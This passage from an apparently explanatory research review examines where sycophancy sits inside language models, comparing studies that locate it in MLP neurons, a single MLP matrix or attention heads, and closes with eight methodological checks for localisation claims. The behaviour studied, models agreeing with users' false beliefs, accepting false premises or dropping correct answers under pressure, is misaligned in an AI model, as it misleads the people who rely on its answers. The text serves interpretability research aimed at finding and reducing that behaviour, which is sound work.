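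Editing a single matrix can change many neurons. Suppose the matrix is W₂, whose rows are the neurons' output vectors. Its dominant part adds s × pᵢ × q to the output vector of neuron i, where s is the singular value, q is a direction in the residual stream and pᵢ is a number for that neuron. Halving s changes neuron i's output vector by −½ × s × pᵢ × q. This affects every neuron with a non-zero pᵢ, possibly all 14,336 in a layer of Llama-3-8B, but changes them all along the same direction. Noël's edit therefore involves few layers and directions but many neurons.

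### Do these accounts conflict?

Part of the disagreement comes from the word. The studies measure different behaviours in different models:

| Study | Behaviour | Location |
|---|---|---|
| *Perturbation Probing* | Going along with a false premise | Ten MLP neurons |
| Genadi and colleagues | Giving up a correct answer when challenged | Heads in the middle layers |
| Pandey | Agreeing with a user's false belief | 11 to 57 heads, depending on the model |
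| *Not Just RLHF* | Giving in to other agents | Attention in layers 14 to 18 |
| Noël | Disavowing a fact when the user believes the opposite | One MLP matrix |

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found that agreeing with a user and praising a user lie along distinct directions, and that researchers can strengthen or weaken either without affecting the other. Pandey found a similar split within agreement. The model used many of the same heads for matters of opinion as for facts, but the heads wrote in almost perpendicular directions in the two cases. A search for "sycophancy neurons" could therefore find different neurons depending on which behaviour its samples contain.

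Attention heads and MLP neurons can both be involved in a single behaviour, such as sycophancy. Only attention can bring the user's opinion to the position where the model writes its answer, and MLP blocks can then turn it into a tendency to agree. Blocking either step would reduce sycophancy, so researchers who blocked either one could reasonably report that they had found where the trait lies.

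The MLP blocks had no measurable effect in *Not Just RLHF*, which seems to contradict this, but copying values between two runs only reveals components whose output differs between them. If an MLP neuron always adds the same small push towards "yes", whether or not anyone is applying pressure, copying its value across would change nothing. Doubling that value could still make the model agree. A weight edit like Noël's might work through such constant contributions, while attention carries the part that varies with the user's opinion.

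A model can also have more than one way to produce a behaviour. In Pandey's 70-billion-parameter models, restoring the normal values of the shared heads was enough to restore the behaviour. Replacing those heads' outputs with their averages had removed the behaviour in a smaller model, but it didn't reliably do so in these, presumably because other components could take over. A researcher who only removed the heads would have concluded that they didn't matter.

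Researchers could test how two proposed locations are related by applying both edits to one model, separately and together, on the same prompts. If each edit fully blocks a step in a single chain, applying both should do no more than applying one. If each location can compensate for the loss of the other, either edit alone should have little effect and both together a large one. If the locations contribute independently, the effects should roughly add up. The published studies mostly use different models and prompts, so their results can't be used for this test.

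### Checks for a localisation claim

1. **Define the behaviour narrowly.** Test reversing an answer, accepting a false premise and flattering the user separately, and give results for each.
2. **Test prediction on new data.** Use new questions, a new subject and, for persona-based searches, new descriptions. Compare with an equal number of random neurons.
3. **Repeat the selection.** Resample the data, change the seed and vary the penalty, then report what share of the neurons survives.
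4. **Look for substitutes.** Remove the selected neurons from the data and train the classifier again. If its accuracy hardly changes, the information is also available elsewhere. The September 2026 re-examination proposes a similar test for edits, using unselected neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones as the control.
5. **Match the controls.** Random neurons should come from the same layers and receive a change of the same overall size. Pandey did the equivalent for attention heads, choosing random heads whose output weights were as large as those of the selected ones. The statistical test should compare the selected set with the random sets directly.
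6. **Edit in both directions and measure capability.** If raising and lowering the neurons both reduce accuracy, damage is the simpler explanation.
7. **Test necessity and sufficiency separately.** Remove the neurons and see whether the trait goes. Then put only their trait-related activations into an ordinary run and see whether it appears. Large models may pass the second test and fail the first.
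8. **Apply equally strong edits elsewhere.** Include attention heads, the remaining MLP neurons and a direction spread across a whole layer. A claim that the trait lies in one place needs evidence that these other edits don't work as well.
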